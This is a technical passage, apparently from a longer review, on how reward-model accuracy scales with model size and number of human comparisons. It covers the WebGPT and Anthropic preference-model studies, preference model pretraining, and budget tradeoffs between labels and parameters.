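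The effect of longer inputs is harder to predict. The summarization reward models took a post of at most 512 tokens and a summary of at most 48. WebGPT's reward models took a question, an answer and all the quoted passages. One example in the paper has an answer of about 130 words and five passages totalling more than 300 words. A labeler's choice might depend on a single claim that the references do not support, but the label does not identify that claim. A reward model might need many comparisons to learn to detect such claims, and a larger one might not learn much faster.

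Long answers seem to be harder for reward models to judge. The reward model trained on *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a dataset for training on long inputs, was less accurate on long-form question answering than on describing structured data in words. The experiment did not vary the model's size, so it does not show that size helps less on long answers.

Larger models are also better at understanding arguments about long answers, which is a reason to expect the opposite. *A Critical Evaluation* includes a test in which models read two WebGPT answers and a labeler's written reason for preferring one, then fill in the reason's hidden references to "A" and "B". Accuracy rose from 40% with 220 million parameters to 65% with 11 billion. If understanding were the main obstacle to predicting labelers' choices, size should have helped WebGPT's reward models more than it did. But this test gave the models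 the labeler's reason, while a reward model has to learn from the choices alone which reasons matter.

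## Anthropic's 2021 comparison of preference models and imitation at each size

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of an assumption behind both OpenAI sweeps, that a reward model is worth training. At each of seven model sizes, they compared a preference model, which learns from both responses in a pair, with a model that learns only to imitate the better one. They did not report the gain per doubling of parameters or comparisons, so the paper cannot settle the disagreement between OpenAI's two results. But they introduced preference model pretraining, an extra training stage that helps large models more than small ones when comparisons are scarce, and so can change the slope of a size sweep.

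### The model family and the two kinds of training

Anthropic used the same seven sizes in this paper and in its 2022 sweep:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Doublings above the smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 512 | 13 million | 0 |
| 6 | 768 | 42 million | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 197 million | 4.0 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 810 million | 6.0 |
| 24 | 3,072 | 2.7 billion | 7.8 |
| 40 | 5,120 | 13 billion | 10.0 |
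| 64 | 8,192 | 52 billion | 12.0 |

Each model's width is 128 times its number of layers. The family covers 12 doublings in parameter count, compared with 6.3 and 7.8 in OpenAI's sweeps. Half of the 12 are at or below 810 million parameters, about where the WebGPT sweep began, so a slope averaged over the whole family would depend heavily on very small models.

To make a preference model, Askell and colleagues added an output layer that computes a score from the internal vector at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last vector can depend on the whole response. The layer has one weight for each entry in the vector, or 8,192 in the largest model. Accuracy seemed to improve when every response ended with the same special token and the score came from that position. Bai and colleagues kept this arrangement in 2022.

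Imitation training teaches a model to predict the words of only the better response in each pair. The resulting model gives no score, but researchers can rank two responses by the probability it assigns to each. Bai and colleagues did this with one of their policies, counting a comparison as correct if the better response had the higher average log-probability per token. The average matters because a longer response nearly always has a lower total probability.

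### Where preference models did better

For summarization, Askell and colleagues used the human comparisons OpenAI released. They made their own split, with about 64,000 pairs for training and 29,000 for testing. The total is larger than the 64,832 comparisons OpenAI announced, probably because the released files also include pairs collected for evaluation. The preference models were far better than the imitation models at predicting which summary people had chosen.

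The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't print their values. Printed values would have allowed a precise check on the gain of 1.8 points per doubling of parameters that OpenAI found on the same data. The training set was about as large as the largest one in OpenAI's sweep. With 29,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Errors of that size for the smallest and largest models, which are 12 doublings apart, would change the gain per doubling by about 0.03 points.

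OpenAI's results fit the finding, since extra parameters helped its reward models more than summarizers that ranked summaries by probability. The test was slightly different, though, because those summarizers were trained to imitate the posters' summaries, not the ones that labelers preferred.

Askell and colleagues found a similar advantage on other ranked tasks, where responses vary by degree. In HellaSwag, for example, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. Preference models did much better than imitation on ranked tasks and often gained more from extra parameters. On binary tasks, where a response is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests, the two methods had similar accuracy and improved with size at similar rates.

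The difference probably arises because the imitation model learns only from correct responses in a binary task, whereas in a ranked task it may learn from the less bad of two poor responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same source, both will be below the median in a quarter of pairs, so a quarter of the responses that the imitation model learns to copy will be worse than the median. A preference model can learn from other pairs that these responses are poor, because some of them, or responses much like them, will lose to better ones.

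A team choosing a model's size therefore may not be able to apply a size curve from one kind of task to the other. For example, a curve measured on code correctness could understate how much size helps a reward model judge summaries. The paper's evidence is a pattern across a handful of datasets, which also differ in length, subject and difficulty.

### How preference model pretraining works

Askell and colleagues added a training stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human comparisons. This stage used votes and edits from the web, which contains millions of these readily available judgements.

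Anthropic's researchers began by building pairs of texts, one ranked above the other, from three websites. They scored each answer on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An answer with 50 upvotes scores 6 and counts as better than one with 3 upvotes, which scores 2. Answers with 6 and 7 upvotes both score 3, so neither counts as better. Reddit also supplied pairs ranked by votes. For Wikipedia, the researchers used edits that other editors had reverted and treated the restored text as better.

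They then converted each ranked pair into two binary ones by attaching a label, "good" or "bad", to the text. If A is better than B, the model learns to score A labelled good above A labelled bad, and B labelled bad above B labelled good. Each new pair contains the same text twice, and only the label differs. Writing v(x) for the score of text x labelled good minus its score labelled bad, the two losses add up to

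loss = −log σ(v(A)) − log σ(−v(B)).

Unlike the ordinary pairwise loss, the binary version trains the model to classify each text separately as good or bad. If an answer is preferred to one alternative but not to another, it appears once as good and once as bad. The total loss from these two appearances is smallest when v is zero, which means the model rates the answer as equally likely to be good or bad.

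Finally, the researchers trained the model on human comparisons with the ordinary pairwise loss and no labels. In their version of the procedure, Bai and colleagues used a tenth of the pretraining learning rate for the web pairs and a hundredth for the human comparisons.

Pretraining on binary pairs prepared preference models better than pretraining on ranked pairs. This is a little surprising, because ranked training did well on ranked tasks. A possible reason is that ranked pretraining teaches the model web voters' preferences, some of which it must then unlearn when its new labelers disagree.

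The choice of website also matters. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba repeated the idea at a larger scale, using ordinary ranked pairs. In a preliminary test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from one forum at a time. The Stack Exchange version matched 62.8% of human votes between chatbot responses, the Quora version 60.2% and the Reddit version 55.1%. A version trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board matched 62.9%, about the same as the version trained on all its boards. Anthropic's mixture may therefore have been weaker than Stack Exchange alone, although Anthropic's models were older and its pairs were prepared differently.

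Other recent methods keep the extra stage but change the task. In *GRAM* (2025), the model first learns to generate two responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then learns to choose between responses. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) followed its pretraining stage with training on 150,000 prompts, for each of which annotators had ranked three responses. These rankings give up to 450,000 pairs, far more than Anthropic had in mind when it designed its stage to reduce the need for human labels.

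### The benefit depends on size

To see how many labels preference model pretraining could save, Askell and colleagues trained preference models on small sets of comparisons, with and without it. With 500 pairs, pretraining raised accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. The model sizes closest to that threshold were 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller.

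The gain may be smaller at 5,000 pairs because models learn some of the same things from the web pairs as from human comparisons. The effect of size is harder to explain. Small models may learn shallow features of popular answers, such as length, that transfer poorly to new tasks, while larger models learn something more general about quality.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on up to 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tested them without any further training. The tests included six sets of questions with checkable answers. With more training pairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six, the 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting, which supports the idea that small models learn shallower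 features. The model size at which the stage starts to help evidently depends on the task, so Anthropic's figure of 1 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

### The effect on a size sweep

A pretraining stage that helps only the larger models makes the size curve steeper. Suppose it adds 5 points at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and nothing at the four smaller sizes. A straight line fitted to all seven sizes would then rise by an extra 0.5 points per doubling, which is more than the whole gain per doubling of parameters in WebGPT. The slope would not change if only the three largest models were compared, but it would rise by 2.8 points per doubling between 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

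The stage also reduces the accuracy gained from each doubling of comparisons. If it adds 5 points with 500 comparisons but only 2 with 5,000, the measured gain from those 3.3 doublings falls by 3 points, or 0.9 per doubling. A sweep run with the stage would therefore show more benefit from parameters and less from comparisons than the same sweep run without it.

Wang and colleagues' results make it possible to check the effect on the size curve with real data. They trained models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three preference datasets, with and without a first stage on web pairs. The table gives the average accuracy on their eight tests with checkable answers, after a correction for length and formatting:

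| Comparisons | 7 billion, without stage | 7 billion, with stage | 72 billion, without stage | 72 billion, with stage | Gain per doubling, without stage | Gain per doubling, with stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 | 67.3% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 800,000 | 72.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

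The first stage doubled the gain from added parameters with 7,000 comparisons, but slightly reduced it with 800,000 because the smaller model benefited more. The three datasets also differ in their sources, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of more comparisons. Within each row, though, the models trained on the same preference data, and only the first stage differed.

The effect was weaker on human votes between chatbot responses, which are closer to what the early sweeps measured. The stage raised the gain per doubling from 0.4 to 0.5 points with 7,000 comparisons and from 0.6 to 0.9 with 100,000, but barely raised it with 800,000. These figures come from one test and two model sizes, so differences of 0.1 points mean little. A reward model for open-ended chat may get much less extra benefit from size than one that has to recognize correct mathematics or code.

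In later Anthropic work, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on OpenAI's summarization comparisons. Accuracy changed fairly sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, rather than following a simple trend with size. They suggest that this may be because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. An uneven benefit from pretraining might also explain it, since all their preference models had been through the extra pretraining stage, and the change occurred in the range where Askell and colleagues had seen that stage begin to help. But the benefit should have mostly faded with tens of thousands of comparisons, which counts against the pretraining explanation. Repeating the sweep without the extra stage could test this.

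OpenAI's summarization study covered the same range of sizes without pretraining on web preferences, but its average slope would not show a jump of this kind. The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data describes only models that had this pretraining.

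## Anthropic's 2022 formula for accuracy on helpfulness data

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the only one of the four studies with a formula. The formula gives a preference model's approximate accuracy from its parameter count and the number of comparisons it trained on. As in WebGPT, doubling the comparisons helped more than doubling the parameters, here about twice as much. The gain per doubling depends on the base of the formula's logarithms, which the paper does not give.

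### The task and the comparisons

Anthropic asked crowdworkers to have open-ended conversations with its language models, requesting help with any text-based task. At each turn, the worker chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

Anthropic picked its regular workers mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. When the team first checked who was most productive, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The team did not remove workers for disagreeing with others, and the crowdworkers matched the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time. The team told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred responses with broken links, and a preference model gains accuracy by predicting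 those choices too.

The team collected the data in three stages, and the responses got better from one to the next:

| Stage | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses, usually 16, according to an earlier preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
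| Online | Policies trained with reinforcement learning and replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Most of the paper's experiments, including the sweep, use only data from the base and rejection sampling stages, which Bai and colleagues call the static dataset. It has 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The paper's standard 95/5 split gives about 91,000 for training and 4,800 for measuring accuracy.

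Workers also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Anthropic left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight. The dataset therefore has no ties, unlike WebGPT's training data. The omitted pairs were probably the hardest to predict, so accuracy is likely to be higher than it would be on all the pairs workers compared, and both slopes are likely to be somewhat steeper.

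Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the family, so every smaller preference model in the sweep was scoring text from a model larger than itself. A reward model for a 7-billion-parameter policy would have to score weaker responses, and the benefit of using a larger reward model could be different for those.

### The formula and a worked example

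The seven preference models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and all of them had been through preference model pretraining. Each trained on the comparisons once, because the team wanted to limit overfitting. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly follows

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. Accuracy is a fraction here, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

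The formula's two divisors are 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. At those values, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives an accuracy of 72%. This is a slight extrapolation, because no model in the sweep was that large. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 71.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model with the same number of comparisons.

For example, for a preference model with 13 billion parameters and 40,000 comparisons, the parameter term is 0.007 × ln(0.13) = −0.014, and the comparison term is 0.015 × ln(0.5) = −0.010. The predicted accuracy is 0.72 − 0.014 − 0.010, or about 69.5%. Doubling the comparisons to 80,000 raises the prediction to 70.6%, while doubling the parameters to 26 billion instead raises it to only 70.0%.

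The number of parameters excludes the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, because Askell and colleagues left them out when they reported the family's sizes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, embeddings would add less than 1% to the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, but would triple the size of the smallest, which has 13 million. The family would then span 10.4 doublings instead of 12, and the same total gain in accuracy would average 0.56 points per doubling instead of 0.49. Anyone who applies the formula to another model family should count parameters the same way.

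### Natural logarithms or base 10

The coefficients 0.007 and 0.015 look as if they might be gains per doubling, but they would be only if the logarithms were base 2. For any other base, the gain per doubling is the coefficient times log 2 in that base:

| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 0.49 points | 0.21 points |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.04 points | 0.45 points |
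| Predicted gap between 13 million and 52 billion parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Predicted accuracy at 13 million, with 80,000 comparisons | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| Predicted accuracy at 52 billion, with 80,000 comparisons | 71.5% | 71.8% |

The natural-log and base-10 versions of the formula predict nearly the same accuracy for the largest model, which is close to the reference point, but differ by more than 3 points for the smallest. The plotted learning curves are therefore a good test of which base the formula uses. The curves for the smallest and largest models should end nearly 6 points apart if the logarithms are natural, and less than half that far apart if they are base 10.

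Other equations in the same paper use natural logarithms. To convert chess-style Elo ratings into preference model scores, Bai and colleagues multiply by (log 10)/400, which they give as roughly 1/174. That is correct if log 10 is the natural logarithm, 2.30, but a base-10 logarithm would give 1/400. In another appendix they write log(64) ≈ 4.2, which is also correct only for natural logarithms. They are unlikely to have switched to base 10 for one equation, so the right gains are almost certainly 0.49 and 1.04 points.

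Each doubling of comparisons adds about 2.1 times as much accuracy as each doubling of parameters (0.015/0.007), whatever the base of the logarithm. The printed coefficients are rounded, so 0.007 could be anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075, and 0.015 anything from 0.0145 to 0.0155. The ratio could therefore be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.4.

The paper gives no standard errors for the coefficients. With 4,800 test comparisons, a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the errors at the seven model sizes were independent, the slope of a line fitted to the accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.06 points per doubling. But all the models share a test set, which should make the differences between sizes more reliable than this estimate implies. Comparisons from the same conversation also resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number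 of unrelated ones. Still, a gain of 0.49 points per doubling is hard to explain as chance. It is also close to WebGPT's 0.4, although the data and models were quite different.

### Reading the effect of data from a single run

D in the formula is the number of comparisons a model had been trained on so far, because Bai and colleagues inferred the effect of dataset size from accuracy partway through training.

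A learning curve needs only one training run and gives as many points as the team wants to measure. Training separately on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of a dataset, as Nakano and colleagues did, takes 1.875 times as much computation as training on all of it once. But the points on one curve share a starting model and an order of comparisons. An unhelpful early batch may therefore affect every later point, and a smooth curve can make the slope look more certain than it is.

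Anthropic also kept the learning rate fixed. Developers often lower it towards the end of training, which tends to raise accuracy. If Anthropic had done this, only the final point would have had the full benefit, and the curve would have been too steep near the end.

Even though the learning rate was fixed, an intermediate point on the curve may show lower accuracy than the best model a team could train on that much data. With only 10,000 comparisons, a team could choose a more suitable learning rate, lower it at the end of training, or go through the data again. The curve probably understates the accuracy possible with a small dataset, and so overstates the gain from adding comparisons.

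The size of this bias is unknown. Under the formula, going from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons adds 3.1 points, or 1.04 per doubling. If careful tuning would add 1 point at 10,000 comparisons and nothing at 80,000, the gain per doubling would fall to 0.7 points, still more than the 0.49 from doubling parameters. Tuning would have to add about 1.7 points at 10,000 comparisons to make the two gains equal, which seems like a lot, especially since WebGPT's reward models did not benefit from more than one pass over the data.

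*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a later study, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on separate training sets of different sizes, using Anthropic's released comparisons, including the harmlessness data. Depending on the model, 10% to 25% of the dataset was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. For a model that ends at 70%, that is 66.5%, a loss of 3.5 points. The formula with natural logarithms also predicts a loss of 3.5 points with a tenth of the data. With base-10 logarithms, the predicted loss would be 1.5 points, and less than 1% of the data would have been enough to reach 66.5%. The study therefore supports both the natural logarithm and, roughly, the slope that Bai and colleagues read from their learning curves.

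A model that reaches 95% of its final accuracy with a tenth of the data has made less than 95% of its final improvement over chance, because guessing already gives 50%. If the final accuracy is 70%, for example, the model has reached 66.5%, which is only about 83% of the improvement.

In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of comparisons than the smaller ones did on all four datasets tested. Anthropic's formula doesn't capture this difference, because it adds the terms for model size and number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons adds 1.04 points at every size. Size may not be the whole reason for the study's result, since its models came from different families and one of the larger ones had already trained on part of Anthropic's data. But preference model pretraining could have had the same effect at Anthropic, because it made large models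 more accurate when comparisons were few. If so, the formula overestimates the gain from doubling the comparisons for the largest models and underestimates it for the smallest.

### What the number of comparisons leaves out

The formula accounts for the number of comparisons but not their kind, which made a large difference to accuracy in this project. When Bai and colleagues tested a preference model trained on all three stages of data, its accuracy was 74% on base comparisons, 70% on rejection sampling comparisons and 67% on online ones. The 7-point drop from base to online comparisons is larger than the 5.8-point difference that the formula predicts between the smallest and largest models in the family.

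The average of the first two accuracies, weighted by the number of helpfulness comparisons in each stage, is 71.8%. The formula gives 72.0% for a 52-billion-parameter model trained on all three stages, so its overall level looks about right for the static data but would be 5 points too high for the online comparisons.

Bai and colleagues suggest several reasons why better responses are harder to rank. Telling two good responses apart may take more ability than spotting a bad one. The training data also has fewer examples of very good responses. When both responses are good, their scores tend to be close, so a small error can reverse their order. In the rejection sampling stage, the earlier preference model had already discarded the responses it scored lowest, which would have removed many of the easy pairs.

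If a team doubles its dataset with more of the same kind of response, the formula suggests a gain of about 1 percentage point in accuracy on a similar test set. But if the new comparisons come from a better policy, accuracy on a mixed test set may well fall, even though the reward model has become more useful.

Anthropic tested the value of newer data while holding the number of comparisons fixed. It trained one preference model on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on an equal mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. It then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each preference model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on the mixture. The formula would give both preference models the same accuracy because they have the same P and D.

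The position of a response in a conversation affected accuracy much less. Preference models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange, and their accuracy hardly changed after that.

### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The formula does not cover the harmlessness comparisons, for which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one in each pair. The preference model was trained to give the chosen response the lower score.

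When Bai and colleagues trained reward models of all seven sizes on both kinds of comparison together, accuracy still rose roughly log-linearly with the number of parameters and comparisons, but less regularly than when they used either kind alone. They think this is because the two kinds of conversation are so different. A response that scores high in one can score low in the other. For example, refusing to answer is often the least harmful response to a dangerous request but is usually unhelpful when the request is ordinary.

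To see how strong the conflict was, the team trained preference models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so that only the proportions changed. Models trained on just one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other, because the preference they had learned was often the reverse of what the other test set required.

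Uneven training mixtures reduced accuracy less in larger models. Averaged over the two test sets, these models' accuracy rose steeply once the training data included a little of each kind, then stayed fairly flat over a wide range of proportions. The smaller models' accuracy changed more gradually and had a more distinct peak, so their developers would have to choose the proportions more carefully. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first classify the conversation by kind and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models may be better at the first step.

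In another experiment, the team kept the data the same and gave the harmlessness comparisons more weight in the loss:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss.

It tried values of λ from 1 to 10. The average of the two accuracies was highest at 2 or 3, which makes sense because the dataset had fewer harmlessness comparisons. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cost the 13-million-parameter model 7.4 points of accuracy on helpfulness, but the 52-billion one only 1.5. (The paper describes the 7.4% once as lost accuracy and once as added error, which fits percentage points.)

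Changing one training setting therefore widened the gap in helpfulness accuracy between the smallest and largest models by 5.9 points, which is as large as the whole gap the formula predicts for models trained on helpfulness alone. A team would be unlikely to choose a weight as extreme as 10, but the gain per doubling of parameters clearly depends on what else the reward model has to learn. For a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, 0.49 points per doubling probably underestimates how much size helps.

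Preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. That is, people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score gap implied.

Adding summarization data did not cause this kind of conflict. When Anthropic combined its own comparisons with the ones OpenAI had released for summarization, large preference models did as well on both as models trained on each separately. Judging summaries apparently does not require a model to reverse anything it has learned about helpful conversation.

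### The same models on OpenAI's summarization data

Bai and colleagues found no simple formula for accuracy on OpenAI's summarization comparisons because it changed too sharply with model size. They presented each comparison as a conversation in which a person asks for a summary of an article and the assistant supplies one. The paper's text places the sharp change between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, a wider range than the graph's caption gives. Only two of their model sizes, 810 million and 2.7 billion, fall strictly inside that range, so they could not locate the change precisely.

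The change may be related, as they tentatively suggest, to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. If so, a preference model may judge text from a much larger model poorly and improve quickly as it approaches that model's size. This would also explain why the helpfulness trend was smoother. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote those responses, so no preference model in the family was larger than the model it judged, and any sharp change might occur at the very top of the size range or beyond it.

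The summarization data makes this explanation less convincing, because OpenAI mixed summaries from models of several sizes with the posters' own. If the threshold depended on the size of the model that wrote the text, this mixture should have blurred it.

OpenAI's results don't show a clear effect of the writer's size either. The advantage of its larger reward model over the smaller one varied about as much between two writers of the same size as between writers of different sizes.

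A direct test would compare responses written by a single model and train reward models both smaller and larger than that model. Repeating the test with responses from a much larger model would show whether the change moves with the size of the model that wrote them. Until someone does this, a team building a reward model to judge summaries cannot safely use an average gain per doubling to choose between, say, 800 million and 3 billion parameters, because the actual gain between those sizes could be much larger or smaller.

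## Converting gains per doubling into a choice between parameters and comparisons

Three of the four studies give a gain per doubling for both parameters and comparisons. A team cannot choose between the two from those gains alone, because doubling a model and doubling a dataset cost different amounts. It first needs the exchange rate, which is the factor by which a model would have to grow to gain as much accuracy as doubling the comparisons would add.

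To derive it, suppose that accuracy follows a log-linear trend in both quantities and that the two gains add up, as they do in Anthropic's formula:

accuracy = c + a log₂ P + b log₂ D.

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, and a and b are the gains per doubling. Doubling D adds b points. Multiplying P by a factor k adds a log₂ k points. The two are equal when log₂ k = b/a, so the exchange rate is

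k = 2^(b/a).

For WebGPT, b/a is 1.8/0.4 = 4.5, and 2^4.5 is about 23. The same calculation for all three studies gives:

| Study | Gain per doubling of parameters | Gain per doubling of comparisons | Exchange rate | Growth in comparisons that matches doubling the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarization | 1.8 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 | 3.1 times |
| Helpfulness | 0.49 points | 1.04 points | 4.4 | 1.4 times |
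| WebGPT | 0.4 points | 1.8 points | 23 | 1.2 times |

At the summarization slopes, a team with a 13-billion-parameter reward model would gain as much accuracy by moving to 20 billion parameters as by doubling its comparisons. At the helpfulness slopes it would need 57 billion parameters, and at WebGPT's it would need 294 billion. In practice, model families come in larger steps than 13 to 20 billion. Moving up one size in Anthropic's family, to a model about four times as large, would raise accuracy as much as having 9.7 times as many comparisons at the summarization slopes, 1.9 times as many at the helpfulness slopes and 1.4 times as many at WebGPT's.

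For helpfulness, the ratio of the gain from doubling parameters to the gain from doubling comparisons is the same whatever the base of the logarithms in Anthropic's formula. The base does change the size of both gains, and so affects whether adding parameters or comparisons is worthwhile.

Small errors in a shallow slope can change the exchange rate a lot, because the slopes are in the exponent. For WebGPT, rounding alone would allow a rate anywhere from about 15 to 39.

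### What comparisons and parameters cost

A team pays for a comparison once and can reuse it to train later reward models. Nakano and colleagues report ten minutes per comparison, so another 16,000 would take about 2,700 hours, or 48 hours for each of the project's 56 contractors if they shared the work equally. The next doubling would take 5,300 hours and would be expected to add the same 1.8 points. Summaries are probably quicker to compare. Stiennon and colleagues write that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. It has about 64,000 comparisons, so each thousand hours adds roughly one minute per comparison.

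Published prices per label vary more than tenfold, largely because some tasks take much longer than others:

- *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports about 8 cents per label for spotting hate speech in TikTok comments. The annotators earned £9 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per label.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of a reward model project, gives 10 to 70 cents per comparison, with each taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.
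- *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites 67 cents per comparison from Google Cloud's annotation service.
- Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate $1.30 to $1.55 from the crowdworker costs of an earlier project.

Even at $1.55 per comparison, WebGPT's contractors would have earned only $9.30 an hour. Labels also take time to collect. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, so 16,000 would have taken five to eight weeks.

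Parameters cost money both in training and every time the reward model scores a response. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the weights requires about 4 more.

Training on the comparisons is cheap. If a question, one answer and its quoted passages come to 1,000 tokens, then 16,000 comparisons, each with two answers, contain 32 million tokens. One pass over them with a 175-billion-parameter model takes 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That costs about $67 at an assumed $2 per 10¹⁸ operations, which is roughly the price of a GPU that rents for $3 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running it 200 times with different learning rates and seeds would cost about $13,000.

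Pretraining is much more expensive. At the same assumed price, each additional billion parameters costs about $4,800 to pretrain on the 400 billion tokens that Anthropic used. A team that starts from an existing pretrained model avoids this cost.

The cost of scoring depends on how many responses the reward model scores. Scoring a million responses of 1,000 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model costs about $52. WebGPT's most efficient configurations used more answers per question with larger models, 16 at 13 billion parameters and 64 at 175 billion. Scoring one question's answers therefore cost 54 times as much with the larger model, about 4.5 cents instead of 0.08 cents.

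### One budget at three exchange rates

Suppose a team has a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 16,000 training comparisons that took ten minutes each. If labelers cost an assumed $20 an hour, another 16,000 comparisons will cost about $53,000. The team could spend the same money on a larger model instead. Using the assumed compute price and response length from above, these are the gains in accuracy:

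| What the $53,000 buys | Size of reward model | Gain at summarization slopes | Gain at helpfulness slopes | Gain at WebGPT slopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 more comparisons | 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | 1.8 points |
| A larger model that will score 100 million responses | 146 billion | 6.3 points | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| A larger model that will score 1 billion responses | 26 billion | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
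| A larger model that the team has to pretrain | 24 billion | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

In the second row, scoring 100 million responses with the original model would cost $5,200. Another $53,000 would pay for a model 11.3 times as large, which is 3.5 doublings. The estimated 6.3-point gain is probably too high, because the summarization sweep stopped at 13 billion parameters.

With 100 million responses to score, the larger model is the better choice at the summarization and helpfulness slopes, but not at WebGPT's. With a billion, it is better only at the summarization slopes. The larger model stops being the better choice at about 47 million responses for WebGPT, 300 million for helpfulness and 1.9 billion for summarization. If the team samples 64 answers to every question, these are about 740,000, 4.7 million and 30 million questions.

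The last row excludes scoring and applies to a team that has not yet pretrained a model and is deciding how large to make it. A team that already had the 13-billion-parameter model would have to start again, and $53,000 would pay for a new model of only 11 billion parameters.

The thresholds are proportional to the price of a comparison. At 67 cents each, the extra comparisons would cost $10,700, and the thresholds would fall to about a fifth of those values, or 9.5 million responses for WebGPT.

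Reinforcement learning usually needs far fewer scores than this. Stiennon and colleagues trained for a million episodes, each with one response to score. They also trained a value network, which predicts the reward while a response is still incomplete. It started from the reward model's weights, so a larger reward model meant a larger value network. They made four training passes over each batch of responses, so the value network needed about 26 operations per parameter and token, compared with 2 for scoring. Scoring and value network training for a million episodes together take as much compute as scoring 14 million responses, which is still below all three thresholds at the $20 wage.

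Actual costs may be much higher than the rule of thumb suggests. Reinforcement learning with the 6.7-billion-parameter models took about 320 GPU-days, which would cost $23,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, while the rule of thumb and the assumed compute price give only about $420 for the same run. GPUs were slower in 2020, and generating text one token at a time uses them inefficiently. A team should measure the cost on its own hardware before relying on thresholds like these.

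The team can also divide its money between the two. If the cost of the model is proportional to P and the cost of labels is proportional to D, the last dollar spent on each should buy the same accuracy. This happens when

spending on parameters / spending on comparisons = a / b.

The best share of total spending to put into parameters is 62% at the summarization slopes, 32% at the helpfulness slopes and 18% at WebGPT's. In the example with 100 million responses, the best division at WebGPT's slopes is a model of about 51 billion parameters and about 11,500 new comparisons, which would add 2.2 points. Spending everything on comparisons would add 1.8 points, and spending everything on the model would add 1.4.

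The slopes in this calculation come from human comparisons and may not apply to comparisons written and judged by AI, which cost little. Banerjee and colleagues put theirs at 1 to 2 cents each, so 16,000 would cost a few hundred dollars at most. When they trained policies directly on such data, without a reward model, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and then progress stalled or reversed. Policies trained on human comparisons for helpfulness improved later and overtook the best policies trained on AI comparisons in two of three model families, but only with about $13,000 of data.

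The quality of comparisons can matter more than their number even at a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model, but 290,000 carefully curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The exchange-rate formula has no term for curation, so it could not have predicted either result.

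### Counting comparisons

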